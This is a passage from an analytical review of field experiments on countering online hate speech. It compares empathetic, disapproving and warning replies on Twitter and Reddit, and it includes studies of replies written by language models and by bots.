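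There is little evidence on anger. Gennaro and colleagues counted 418 answers from senders to their replies, of which 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the replier, 13 were apologetic and the rest were neutral. None of their strategies seemed to provoke more attacks than the others. They also counted likes and retweets of the hateful posts, but did not measure whether bystanders attacked the senders, the outcome Smith's argument predicts.

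No one has cleanly tested compassion against shared pain in this setting. Bilewicz and colleagues wrote their empathy message with Bloom in mind, reminding aggressive Reddit users that there were "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the screen". Verbal aggression fell afterwards, but no comparison group got a message about the victim's pain alone. Much of the 2018 canvassing script also fits Bloom's view. It asked voters to remember someone being kind to them, which was meant to make them value compassion, and didn't ask them to share anyone's suffering. Canvassers had tried asking voters about a time they had shown compassion to someone else, but felt that this produced less understanding of what immigrants go through.

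A cautious writer might leave out the hurt the message causes and write, "Whoever moves into the next flat will need a doctor too, and they'd probably sign a petition for a bigger surgery." The writer would then be encouraging the sender to care about the newcomers' welfare without describing an injury that bystanders might want to avenge.

### When perspective taking hardens opinions

Itzchakov and DeMarree describe experiments in which people imagined themselves in the position of someone who disagreed with them, and became less open to that person's view. The effect was stronger when they thought the other person's values were the opposite of their own than when they saw the values as similar. Arguing a case that conflicts with your own values is uncomfortable, and people seem to respond by rejecting it.

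Those participants were imagining an opponent in an argument, but the target of a hateful post may not have argued for anything. Asking the sender to "imagine reading this about yourself" requires them to picture an unpleasant experience. This is much less likely to backfire than asking them to "imagine why somebody would want open borders", which requires them to argue for a policy they hate. The sender may still treat the target as an opponent, though, if they see every immigrant as a representative of the other side. That is a reason to begin with something the sender and the target both value, such as safe streets for their children.

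Which kind of empathy helps a person may also depend on whether they feel powerless. In a study that brought Israelis and Palestinians together, Israelis' attitudes became less extreme when they took the Palestinians' perspective, while Palestinians' attitudes did so when Israelis listened to them. Itzchakov and DeMarree report that the researchers attributed this to the difference in power between the groups.

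An immigrant has, by most measures, less power than the person who wrote our post, but that person may not feel more powerful. Someone who believes that the council, the landlords and the surgery all ignore people like them may need to be heard before they can consider anyone else's troubles. That would explain why campaigners value listening so much, although the video experiment gives reason to doubt that listening adds to persuasion once someone has told a good story.

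### From a doorstep to a public reply

A canvassing conversation is more favourable to persuasion than a reply on social media in nearly every way. The canvasser can ask a question, wait, and follow up on the answer. A voter who has never spoken publicly about immigrants can change their mind in private, but someone who has posted a hostile message has already taken a public position, and people tend to defend opinions they have committed to, sometimes by becoming more extreme.

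Some of the effect is lost because people don't engage. When canvassers telephoned voters about transgender rights instead of visiting them, the effect was 0.04 SD, half the effect of visits. Among people who got into the conversation, it was 0.08 SD by phone and 0.10 SD in person. The calls were nearly as persuasive as the visits, but more people avoided them, and a reply on a website is easier to avoid than either.

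*Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* (Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans, 2026) reports experiments that paired people who disagreed about subjects such as legalizing drugs. In pooled results from three of the experiments, people who spoke felt they understood each other better than people who wrote, by 0.38 SD, and felt slightly less conflict. Speakers also used more receptive language, meaning words that signal openness to the other person's view. Receptive wording made more difference in writing, where people used less of it, so a phrase like "I may be wrong about the surgery, but I think..." could help more in a written reply than in a spoken conversation.

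One of those experiments compared a single exchange of views with several, and found no significant difference in understanding or conflict. That is mildly encouraging for one-off replies, but the estimate was imprecise, and both people had agreed to discuss the subject. Longer text conversations can change minds. Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice and Support for Religious Nationalism Through Conversations on WhatsApp*, paired Hindus and Muslims in India to chat for five days, and found that the chats greatly reduced the Hindus' prejudice against Muslims. Conversations about subjects other than politics reduced it most. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, found that a canvassing conversation with a language model could also change attitudes.

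Storytelling seems the part of canvassing most likely to work in a single reply, because the canvassing experiments show that a story can move people who contribute nothing themselves. But a reply leaves little room for a story. The restaurant video has a setting, a villain and a rescue, and the canvasser then discussed it with the voter, whereas "She read your post on her break" is one sentence from a stranger. Gennaro and colleagues had expected stories to do best on Twitter too, but the analogical message did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. They suggest that reminding the sender of their own bad experience takes less space because the sender already knows the story.

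A public reply can also influence the sender in a way that a doorstep conversation can't, because other people are watching. Gennaro and colleagues point out that a sender might delete a post because the reply changed their mind, or because the post stopped getting likes and became embarrassing. Only the first is the change in attitude that canvassers measure. An embarrassed sender may still believe that nobody should trust immigrants around their things, and may say so among friends.

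## Whether empathy works better than disapproval or warnings

The voters who talked to canvassers had signed up for a series of surveys, so researchers could ask them afterwards how they felt about immigrants. People who insult immigrants on Twitter haven't agreed to surveys, so researchers who reply to them have to judge the reply by what the poster does next, mainly whether they delete the post and what they write over the following weeks.

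Two field experiments on Twitter tested short replies written by people. In both, users deleted more of their posts after an empathetic reply than after no reply. It is much less clear whether empathy works better than a plain objection, and some researchers think the most important factors are who objects and who is watching.

### The two Twitter experiments

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, searched English-language tweets for slurs and other xenophobic terms between November 2020 and January 2021. They read the most negative ones by hand to confirm that they attacked immigrants or minorities. That gave them 1,350 users, whom they had assigned at random. Two fifths of those assigned got no reply. The others got one public reply within a day, from one of six accounts that the researchers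 ran themselves. The accounts had about 100 followers each and gave no clue to the owner's sex or ethnicity. There were three kinds of reply:

- Empathy, in a message telling the sender, for instance, that "it really hurts" African Americans to see such language.
- A warning of consequences, for example "Hey, remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too".
- Humour, in the form of a picture of an animal getting in the way of something, with a caption telling the sender to stop tweeting.

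Senders who received the empathy message were 8.4 percentage points (0.21 SD) more likely to delete their post, and over the next four weeks they posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets (0.10 SD). Neither the warning nor the humour had a consistent effect.

The evidence for these effects is weaker after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the message had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For deletion it was 0.009. But the team tested six outcomes for each message, which made it more likely that at least one p-value would be low by chance. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. Deletion had the smallest, so its p-value is multiplied by six and rises to 0.053, just above the threshold. The p-value for later xenophobic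 posts rises from 0.056 to 0.112. A joint test of whether each message changed any of the main outcomes gave a p-value of 0.017 for empathy, 0.285 for humour and 0.633 for the warning, so the empathy message probably had some effect.

The drop in later hateful posts is the less certain of the two results. Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* reports that senders posted about a third fewer racist or xenophobic comments after an empathetic reply. However, the researchers had planned to test xenophobic tweets as a share of all the sender's tweets, not the count alone, and that share did not clearly change. Senders in the empathy group also posted 91.6 fewer tweets overall, so the reply may have made them post less in general. Hangartner told the lab that "we have certainly not found a panacea".

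In the second experiment, the following winter, Gennaro and colleagues replied to Twitter users who were mostly in the United States. They used the three perspective-centred messages described earlier and a fourth that expressed disapproval. The disapproval message began "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this" and added that Twitter is nicer when people are respectful. The final sample was 2,102 users, of whom 632 got no reply, 377 got the disapproval message and 1,093 got one of the perspective-centred messages.

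| Over the next four weeks | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who deleted the post (%) | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Xenophobic share of the sender's later tweets (%) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Likes per post | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Retweets per post | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The difference in deletions between the perspective-centred replies and no reply is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.003 before correction and 0.012 after. Later xenophobic tweets, shown in the table's second row, halved after either kind of reply, but they were so rare to begin with that neither fall was statistically significant.

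Of the three messages, the one closest to the first experiment's empathy message told the sender how a friend or colleague from the group had felt. It raised deletions by 0.12 SD, or about 3 percentage points (p = 0.050 before correction and 0.200 after), which is less than half the effect in the first experiment. Gennaro and colleagues had predicted that this message would do best of the three, but it didn't.

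### Replies per deletion

In the second experiment, the gap between 5.1 and 8.7 percent is 3.6 points, so a volunteer would have to send about 28 perspective-centred replies (1 divided by 0.036) to get one deletion that would not have happened anyway. With the first experiment's gap of 8.4 points, it would take about 12 replies.

The estimates of 12 and 28 replies per deletion are both uncertain. The reported standard errors allow for anything from 7 to about 50 in the first experiment and from 17 to about 80 in the second, so the ranges overlap. People in the first experiment also deleted more often in general. About a fifth of all senders deleted their posts, compared with about 7 percent in the second. The first rate is inferred from the effect, which equals both 8.4 percentage points and 0.21 SD, because the spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends on how often it happens. Part of the difference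 in deletion rates arises because the first team kept the 74 people who deleted their tweet before any reply could go out, whereas the second team left such people out.

A volunteer who answers ten posts a day would send about 30 replies in three days and see two or three of the posts deleted. One or two of those would have been deleted without her reply, and she can't know which. She would also get answers, and in the second experiment hostile answers far outnumbered the 13 apologies. About 120 of the senders who got a reply deleted their post, so nearly all of them must have done so without apologizing.

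### Why the gap does not show that empathy beats disapproval

The second experiment doesn't show that only empathy works. The effect of empathy was statistically significant and the effect of disapproval was not, but each test compared one message with sending no reply, and neither compared the two messages with each other.

The disapproval message raised deletions by 0.06 SD, with a confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.18. That range includes both zero and 0.14, the effect of the perspective-centred messages. The data are therefore consistent with disapproval having no effect, and almost as consistent with it working as well as empathy. The disapproval group was about a third the size of the combined perspective-centred group, which made its estimate less precise.

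Gennaro and colleagues compared three perspective-centred messages directly with disapproval. The most effective one, which asked senders to recall being attacked themselves, raised deletions by 0.13 SD more than disapproval did (p = 0.100). The other two raised them by about 0.07 SD more (p = 0.38 and 0.35). Together, the three messages raised deletions by 2.1 percentage points more than disapproval, and a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a range from 1 point in favour of disapproval to 5 points in favour of empathy.

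Settling the question would take many more people. Researchers would need about 2,500 senders for each message to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 6.6 and 8.7 percent, while Gennaro and colleagues had 2,102 in the whole experiment.

The messages were also less different than their names suggest. The disapproval message included some empathy for the sender ("I understand you're angry"), and the rest of it was very mild. Nobody tested a blunter message such as "This is racist, take it down." The reply saying that language like this hurts African Americans also implicitly objects to the language, so the sender learns that a stranger has noticed the post and minds. The appeal to the target's feelings can account for at most the 2.1-point difference in the second experiment, and some of the 3.6 points probably comes from having anyone object at all.

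An experiment could measure the effect of getting any reply at all by sending some people a neutral one, such as "What made you write this?" Gennaro and colleagues decided against this because they feared that a harmless comment under a hateful post would help the post spread. That is a decent reason, but it leaves the effect of a neutral reply unknown.

The first experiment had no disapproval message, so it provides evidence only against the warning and the humour. The warning did badly, but the setting may partly explain that. A stranger on Twitter can't make anyone's family look at a tweet, and someone with an anonymous account has nothing to fear from their family anyway. On a town's social media page, relatives and colleagues of the person who wrote the post about immigrants may well be reading, so a warning like "Remember that people at work can see this" would be more credible and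 perhaps more threatening.

### The case for norms and social cost

People may also delete hateful posts because a reply persuades them that their own group would disapprove, even if they feel nothing for the target. They insult outsiders partly to show their group that they belong, so what they post may depend on what they think the group will approve of. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that kept the wording of the replies the same and changed who sent them.

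In the summer of 2015, Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, sampled 242 white men on Twitter who had aimed a racist slur at another user and who regularly used offensive language. Those who got a reply all got the same one, reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt" by such harassment. Each account that sent it had a cartoon face with either light or dark skin, a name to match, and either fewer than a dozen followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

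Only the white account with many followers made a clear difference. Over the following week, the men it messaged reduced their daily use of the slur by 0.26 more than the comparison group did. The difference averaged 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and it was gone after two months. Munger estimates that the 50 men messaged by this account used the word 186 fewer times in the month than they otherwise would have.

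Munger's result is hard to explain by empathy, although his message appealed to it. The slur hurt the people it targeted just as much whichever account pointed this out. If thinking about that hurt had changed the men's behaviour, the message should also have worked when it came from a black man with four followers, and arguably worked better.

Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, found something similar in the Arab world. They tested five replies in a sample of 957 Twitter users who had used slurs against Shia Muslims. One reply appealed to no shared identity. The other four reminded the user of a common Arab or Muslim identity, with or without an endorsement from prominent figures. Only the reply that combined Muslim identity with an endorsement had a detectable effect. It reduced anti-Shia tweets by about one per person on the first day, and the effect lasted into the second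 half of the month. Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious leaders act as "social referents", the people others look to when they want to know what is acceptable.

The size of that effect should be treated with some caution. In the second half of the month, senders who got the endorsed religious message posted 6.4 fewer anti-Shia tweets than the comparison group, relative to what each had posted before. But the median sender posted one such tweet in that period and the most prolific posted 385, so a few very active accounts could strongly affect the average. The effects were not significant in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, perhaps because war makes a stranger's criticism seem trivial, or because only 183 of the senders lived there.

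*Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2024) studied newcomers to Reddit forums devoted to hating some group. Its first version covered 25 forums and reported that polite objections had no effect, while hostile ones drove newcomers away. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) estimated the effect of hostile objections at about 10 percent, which seemed to justify rude replies.

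A revised analysis by Hickey and colleagues, covering 104 hate forums and 16,513 matched sets of three newcomers, reverses the earlier result. The newcomers in each set had posted similar hateful comments in similar circumstances, but one got a reply objecting to the comment, one got some other reply, and one got none. An objection lowered the chance that the newcomer would post in another thread of the forum by 2.0 percent. Non-toxic objections had the same effect as objections overall, and toxicity did not increase the effect. More toxic replies were more likely to get toxic answers.

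In the same analysis, newcomers to hate forums were more likely to return when others approved of what they wrote. A reply containing hate speech raised the chance of return by 3.1 percent. Upvotes on a newcomer's first comment were also associated with returning, more strongly in hate forums than in ordinary ones. Newcomers who met with an objection were slightly more likely to leave.

The Reddit evidence is weaker than an experiment because nobody assigned the replies at random, and matching can only balance the differences that researchers measured. The software that identified objections was right about 81 percent of the time. People who left may have moved to a worse forum or kept reading without posting.

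### What the norms view has trouble explaining

The warning in the first Twitter experiment had no consistent effect, which suggests that fear of social disapproval doesn't fully explain why some replies work. The warning came from the same accounts as the empathy message and mentioned the sender's own friends and family, whose opinion presumably matters more than a stranger's. A defender of the norms view could answer that a warning from a stranger doesn't show what the sender's friends really think, in the way that an endorsement from a religious leader does. That is plausible, but it implies that the empathy message, which came from the same strangers, worked in some other way.

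Munger's *Don't @ Me* describes a later experiment on replies to people in uncivil partisan arguments during October 2016. Replies with a moral appeal reduced the incivility more than replies without one.

Munger's first experiment has the same statistical weakness as the comparison between empathy and disapproval. Each kind of account had only 44 to 50 men, and Munger compared each group with the men who got no reply. Only the white account with many followers produced a statistically significant fall in slur use, but the other three also produced falls, which were smaller and less certain. This is weak evidence that the white account with many followers was better than all the others. Siegel and Badaan have stronger evidence that their successful message was better than the other four, because its estimated effect was much larger and several of the others had estimates close to zero.

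Munger never varied the words, so the experiment also can't show that a high-status white account would have done as well with "Don't use that word." Perhaps the men took the appeal to empathy seriously only when it came from someone they respected. In that case both camps would be partly right, because the sender's status would have made the men listen and the thought of real people being hurt would have helped persuade them.

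The practical advice for the town's social media page is the same under either interpretation. A reply to the post about immigrants will probably have more effect if it comes from the man who coaches the under-twelves than from an account created last month. It is still unclear what the coach should write.

### What works in ordinary arguments

In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025) studied what people write on their own, rather than the campaigner-recommended messages that experimenters choose. They analysed 130,127 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 to 2018, a period when large numbers of refugees arrived and two organised groups were active, one pushing anti-immigrant messages and the other opposing that group. Software trained on human judgements scored more than a million tweets for hate, toxicity,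 type of argument and emotional tone.

The researchers then looked at what tended to follow each kind of tweet, in a person's next tweet after a reply, in the rest of a discussion, and from one day to the next. At all three levels, stating an opinion without insulting anyone worked best, even without supporting facts. Sarcasm also helped, especially when the organised groups were around. Providing evidence, asking real questions and pointing out contradictions had mixed results, lowering toxicity but making the language more like that of the organised groups.

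Two of the findings seem, at first sight, to count against empathetic replies. Tweets that mentioned a social group, whether the writer's own or another, were often followed by more hate, even when the mention was friendly. This could be a problem for a reply that asks somebody to think of an immigrant family, since it has to mention immigrants. When a reply expressed sadness, the recipient's next tweet tended to be worse, which might be a problem for any message about how much a post hurts.

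But those are general patterns in angry political argument. Appeals to empathy for the victims were too rare for Lasser and colleagues to draw conclusions about them, though they say such appeals might also have made the discussions more civil. So hardly anyone on German Twitter answered hate in the way that campaigners recommend. The researchers also ask whether it's better to teach people an unfamiliar method or to encourage a slightly weaker one that they already use.

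The German result supports staying calm and saying what you think, but it isn't evidence that disapproval works. The category of plain opinion includes remarks such as "most people don't care what politics are pursued", which tell nobody off. The closest example to a telling-off is a suggestion to write that one is "very disappointed" with a presenter's moderation instead of shouting "Lying media!" A calm statement of opinion in reply to the post about immigrants might be "I don't see it that way. The surgery was just as full ten years ago."

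Nobody assigned these replies at random, and people may be more likely to offer calm opinions to opponents who already seem reasonable. Lasser and colleagues partly addressed this by matching tweets on their language and on features of the user and the discussion. They found the same pattern at every level of analysis, which is reassuring, but the analyses of whole discussions and days can't establish cause and effect.

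### Through the bystanders

Everyone else in the thread can read a public reply, so it may affect them before it affects the author. Someone about to like the post about immigrants reads "She read your post on her break" underneath, feels uneasy and scrolls on. The post collects fewer likes, the platform's ranking software shows it to fewer people, and the author gets less of the attention they were enjoying. Eventually the author deletes the post or moves on to another subject, but still has the same opinion of immigrants.

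The likes in the second Twitter experiment fit this explanation. Posts with no reply averaged 1.98 likes, and posts with a perspective-centred reply averaged 0.91. The p-value for this difference was 0.040 before correction and 0.080 after.

Some of that fall in likes is automatic, because Gennaro and colleagues counted a deleted post as having no likes. If 5.1 percent of unanswered posts scored zero because their senders deleted them, the remaining posts averaged about 2.08 likes. With 8.7 percent deleted and everything else unchanged, the average over all posts would be about 1.90. Deletion would then explain less than 0.1 of a total drop of more than 1. This estimate assumes that the deleted posts were of average popularity, but senders may have been more likely to delete posts that were attracting attention.

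A few popular posts could also have produced the gap. Likes had a mean below 2 and a standard deviation of about 8, which happens when most posts get none and a few get dozens. But Gennaro and colleagues report similar results after transforming the figures to reduce the influence of such posts. Retweets also fell, most after the message about a friend or colleague, but none of those falls was significant.

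The largest experiment on the bystander route used video advertisements rather than replies. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users of X (formerly Twitter) in Nigeria who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. For 20 weeks, the researchers targeted about half of these users with a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour. The targeted users posted 2.5 percent less hate than the others. Fewer than half of them received the video, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 5.5 percent. About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. As in the study by Hangartner and colleagues, people also posted less overall, in this case by 4.6 percent.

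The more useful evidence on bystanders comes from 400 accounts that were not in the experiment but whose posts the participants had often shared. The owners of these accounts never got the video, but by chance some had more of their audience in the group that did. For each extra percentage point of the audience in that group, participants shared the account's hateful posts 2.9 percent less. People outside the experiment shared them about 2.1 percent less, though that result was less certain (p = 0.075). At the accounts' actual levels of exposure, this comes to roughly half as many shares.

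So it's possible to reduce the reach of hateful posts without addressing the people who write them. Jahani and colleagues think X's ranking explains why people outside the experiment also shared less, since a post that gets less attention appears in fewer feeds. The effect appeared for accounts that posted relatively little but not for the most active ones, whose audiences may be too large for a few lost shares to matter. The experiment doesn't show whether the people who wrote those posts then wrote less hate, which is the last step in the bystander account.

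### Telling persuasion from embarrassment

A reply could get a post deleted by changing the sender's mind, by embarrassing the sender in front of others who read it, or by discouraging bystanders from rewarding the post, even if the sender never reads the reply. An ordinary public reply could work in all three ways at once, so neither Twitter experiment can separate their effects.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing who can see the reply. One group of senders would get a private message. A second group's posts would, with the platform's help, appear with a reply that every reader except the sender can see. A third group would get a normal public reply, and a fourth would get no reply. The wording would be the same for the first three groups. The three explanations predict different patterns of deletion across the groups.

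| Who can read the reply | If replies change the sender's mind | If replies embarrass the sender | If replies discourage bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sender | More deletions | Little change | Little change |
| Only the bystanders | No change | No change | More deletions |
| Everyone | More deletions | More deletions | More deletions |

If all three explanations are partly true, the pattern would be mixed, and the size of the effect in each row would show how much each explanation contributes. The researchers could also record likes hourly while a post was still up, so that deletions didn't distort the count. To learn what senders think as well as what they post, they could use a survey that looks unrelated, like the one Broockman and Kalla used in Miami, though many senders would ignore it.

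To test empathy as well, half of the replies in each row would appeal to the target's feelings and half would simply object. If empathy works better because it changes minds, its advantage should be largest in the private message, where there is no audience. If empathetic replies and objections work equally well in private and in public, the campaigners would need another reason to prefer empathy, such as how the replies make the targets feel.

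With 2,500 senders in each of the six groups that get replies, someone has to write 15,000 messages, each for a particular post and usually within a day of that post. Hangartner had a class of graduate students to help, and neither Twitter experiment needed more than about 1,700 replies. A language model could write all 15,000 in an afternoon, and in 2024 Bär and colleagues used one to answer hateful posts on X.

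## Whether a machine-written reply to hate works

Bär and colleagues searched X on weekdays between 7 June and 26 July 2024 for original posts containing any of a list of hateful terms, and checked the results by hand. They then randomly assigned the users to five groups. One group got no reply, and each user in the other four got one public reply that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. Either Meta's Llama 3 had written the reply for that post, or the researchers had written it in advance to suit any post. The final sample had 2,664 users, after the researchers removed 15 people who opted out and accounts that X had suspended or that had changed their privacy settings.

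Each kind of prewritten reply had five versions. One empathy version reminded the sender that there is "a human with feelings behind every screen" and asked for kindness. One warning began "The internet has a long memory" and said the sender could come to regret the post.

The researchers told Llama to write empathetic replies by working out why a post was harmful and how its targets would feel, then answering in 30 to 40 words without being confrontational. When one user asked why Muslims hated Christians so much, Llama replied that the user might feel frustrated by a lack of support but that it was unfair to generalize about a whole community. The researchers checked the tone of each reply.

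The researchers followed the users for two weeks after the reply. They measured toxicity with software that scores how rude or hostile a post is, and compared each user's average score with their average from the two weeks before the reply.

| Over the next two weeks | No reply | Generic empathy | Llama empathy | Generic warning | Llama warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who deleted the post (%) | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
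| Hateful posts per sender | 9.07 | 9.20 | 8.18 | 8.04 | 9.16 |
| Change in average toxicity (%) | +3.4 | +3.0 | +9.7 | +1.9 | +4.5 |

Empathy seems to have made people less likely to delete their posts. After adjusting for differences between users, such as their follower counts and earlier hateful posts, Bär and colleagues estimate that Llama's empathetic replies lowered the deletion rate by 2.9 percentage points (p = 0.035) and the generic ones by 2.6 points (p = 0.055).

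Only the generic warning significantly reduced later hateful posts, by about one per sender over the two weeks (p = 0.022). It didn't reliably increase deletions. Senders who got Llama's warnings wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic ones (p = 0.032).

None of the four replies changed toxicity significantly compared with no reply. In a direct comparison, toxicity rose 2.8 percentage points more after Llama's empathetic replies than after the generic ones (p = 0.048). The raw gap in the table is 6.7 points, so more than half of it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between users. Relative change is also an unstable measure, since a rise in someone's average score from 0.04 to 0.08 counts as a 100 percent increase even though both scores are very low.

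These p-values look less impressive given how many tests Bär and colleagues ran. They ran 18, comparing four replies with no reply on three outcomes, and Llama's replies with the generic ones on the same outcomes for each strategy. The correction used in the first Twitter experiment would raise even the smallest p-value to about 0.2.

Their article has the claim that generative AI "may backfire" in its title, but the results on the three outcomes are mixed. Compared with senders who got no reply, those who got Llama's empathetic replies deleted fewer posts but later posted slightly less hate, though the second difference could easily be chance. The experiment gives no good reason to think that Llama's replies worked better than no reply, and the evidence that they did harm is weaker.

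### Why empathy did worse than before

Empathetic messages increased deletions in both earlier Twitter experiments, and the warning in the first had little effect. Bär and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

One of the researchers' explanations is that senders realized a machine was writing to them and resented it. They cite research on the label effect and evidence that people are more likely to recognize tailored messages as machine-written. But the generic empathy messages, which people wrote, did about as badly on deletions as Llama's, and the researchers didn't ask senders whether they suspected a machine. Suspicion might still explain why Llama's warnings did worse than the generic ones, but it can't be the whole reason that empathy failed.

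Another explanation is that the platform had changed. Bär and colleagues cite reports that X had become more hostile since the earlier experiments, so people who post hate there may face fewer repercussions. X Premium subscribers fit this explanation, because X promotes their posts and a larger audience gives them less reason to listen to a stranger's plea for kindness. After Llama's empathetic replies, they posted more hate than non-subscribers did (p = 0.012).

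This explanation has a problem, because a platform with few penalties should also weaken warnings, yet the generic warning did best. Perhaps it worked because it mentioned employers, friends and family, who can disapprove of a post whatever X does about it.

The messages also differed. Hangartner and colleagues had told senders that their language hurt a particular group, such as African Americans. The generic empathy messages in the 2024 experiment didn't name anyone and tended to end with slogans about building a kinder world, which would sound trite under the post about immigrants.

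Some of the senders hadn't attacked a minority. The search terms included "nazi" and "parasite", so the sample included someone who had called Joe Biden a Nazi. Llama replied that the label was disrespectful to the people who suffered under the Nazi regime. That's a fair point, but it appeals to empathy for people the post wasn't about. An appeal to empathy needs a victim whom the sender has hurt and might come to care about.

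Llama's replies usually named the group under attack and still did no better, which is evidence against vagueness as the main problem. Their style may have put readers off instead. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' replies to hateful messages with replies that nonprofit staff had helped write. The human replies averaged 25 words and required about a ninth-grade reading level. The models' replies averaged between 52 and 122 words, depending on the model and prompt, and usually required some college education. Bär and colleagues kept Llama's replies short, so length wasn't the problem, but wording such as "perceived lack of support" still sounds like an official statement.

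The small number of deletions also matters. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had some 530 people. About 38 people deleted their post without any reply, 21 after generic empathy and 20 after Llama's empathy. Bär and colleagues think it unlikely that their experiment was too small, since it had more participants than the earlier ones. But because those participants were divided among five groups, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a rise in deletions only if it was about 5 percentage points or more. The perspective-centred replies of Gennaro and colleagues had raised deletions by 3.6 points.

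All four replies also share one comparison group, so if a few extra people in that group happened to delete their posts, every reply would look worse than it was. However, chance probably can't explain the whole conflict. The p-value for generic empathy implies a range from about 5 points fewer deletions to no change, while the range for the perspective-centred replies in the earlier experiment is about 1 to 6 points more. I suspect that a change in the platform or the messages removed the benefit of empathy, and that chance then made a reply with no effect look harmful.

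### Bots that post what people wrote

A program can also deliver replies without writing them. In their 2021 study on Reddit, Bilewicz and colleagues built a bot that watched two forums for about six months, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, and replied whenever its software detected a personal attack. It assembled each reply from modules that people had written in advance. It opened with a friendly greeting, followed by one of three messages:

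- Disapproval, such as a request to avoid hurtful language, after a line saying that the bot understood how the person felt.
- An abstract norm, such as the thought that everyone would enjoy the discussion more if people treated each other with respect.
- Empathy, such as a reminder that people are fragile.

The researchers measured what share of each person's comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply. They compared 454 people who got a reply with 437 from other forums who didn't.

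| Group | People | Attacks before (% of comments) | Attacks after (% of comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Abstract norm | 141 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| No reply | 437 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Someone who writes 200 comments in two months would go from five attacks to four after the empathy message. All three messages did better than no reply, but the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.68).

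The comparison with no reply is shaky because Bilewicz and colleagues didn't assign people at random. The two groups came from different forums with different habits. The bot also replied to people just after an attack, when they may have been in an angry spell that would have passed anyway, whereas the researchers picked a random date for each person in the group that got no reply.

They also kept only people who commented at least as often after that date as before it. This excluded anyone who took offence and left, or who calmed down and wrote less. Other studies count such changes as results, as Hickey and colleagues did when newcomers left hate forums.

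Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, fixed the biggest of these problems by randomly assigning Reddit users the first time the team's software detected them insulting someone. The bots replied with one of 35 messages the team had written, which used several strategies for calming people down. The replies reduced the rate of insults. Appreciation worked best, and some strategies didn't work.

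The team kept its bots out of forums about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights, where teasing was often normal, because a team member who posted replies by hand during a pilot concluded that bots would be unwelcome there. Bilewicz and colleagues had run half of their study in a men's rights forum, so a bot's replies may reduce attacks even where the bot is unwelcome.

Both studies support automatic replies to personal insults. They provide little evidence about whether a language model can write good replies, because people wrote every message. They also provide little evidence about replies to hatred of a group, which is different from a personal insult. The post about immigrants insults no one in the thread, so neither bot would have been built to answer it.

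### An openly labelled bot and its bystanders

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what bystanders think of replies to hate that are openly machine-written. They built Civilbot, which posts replies written by GPT-5, and gave it a tag that identified it as the platform's own. The participants were 52 people in China, aged 18 to 27, who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. On a simulated version of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, each participant read eight hateful posts, saw Civilbot answer each one, and rated the answers.

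The researchers varied whether Civilbot reasoned or appealed to emotion, whether its tone was friendly or sharp, and whether it asked a question. Under the post about immigrants, a reasoned reply might explain how the surgery allocates appointments, while an emotional one might say "I stand with the families you're talking about."

Participants thought the reasoned replies were better argued than the emotional ones, by about 0.4 SD, and accepted them more readily, by about 0.5 SD. The advantage in quality was large when the tone was friendly and not significant when it was sharp. However, reasoned replies did no more than emotional ones to make participants confident about answering hate themselves or willing to join in.

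The result is stronger evidence against a bot declaring feelings than against kindness, and it doesn't quite show that reason works better than empathy. Wang and colleagues classed both denouncing the sender and supporting the target as emotional, though these are very different, and they classed warnings as reasoned. A friendly tone, which could include empathy, went well with reasoning.

The interviews suggest why. One participant called Civilbot "just a void machine" and said its solidarity changed nothing, whereas a person who said the same thing would probably mean it. Similarly, Rubin and colleagues found that in private messages, people accepted a machine's understanding more readily than its care.

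Others liked having Civilbot there. Some found it reassuring in comment sections full of racism, and one remarked that "People usually won't argue with a robot." Its replies affected what bystanders planned to do in different ways. Some took a good reply as encouragement to speak up, while others felt they no longer needed to. A poor reply discouraged some people and provoked others into correcting it.

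Overall, participants rated Civilbot 3.3 out of 5 for credibility and 2.8 for the strength of its reasons. They found many of its arguments shallow or formulaic. Nobody saw the same reply under a human name, so the study can't separate the effect of the label from the quality of the text.

### Conversations instead of single replies

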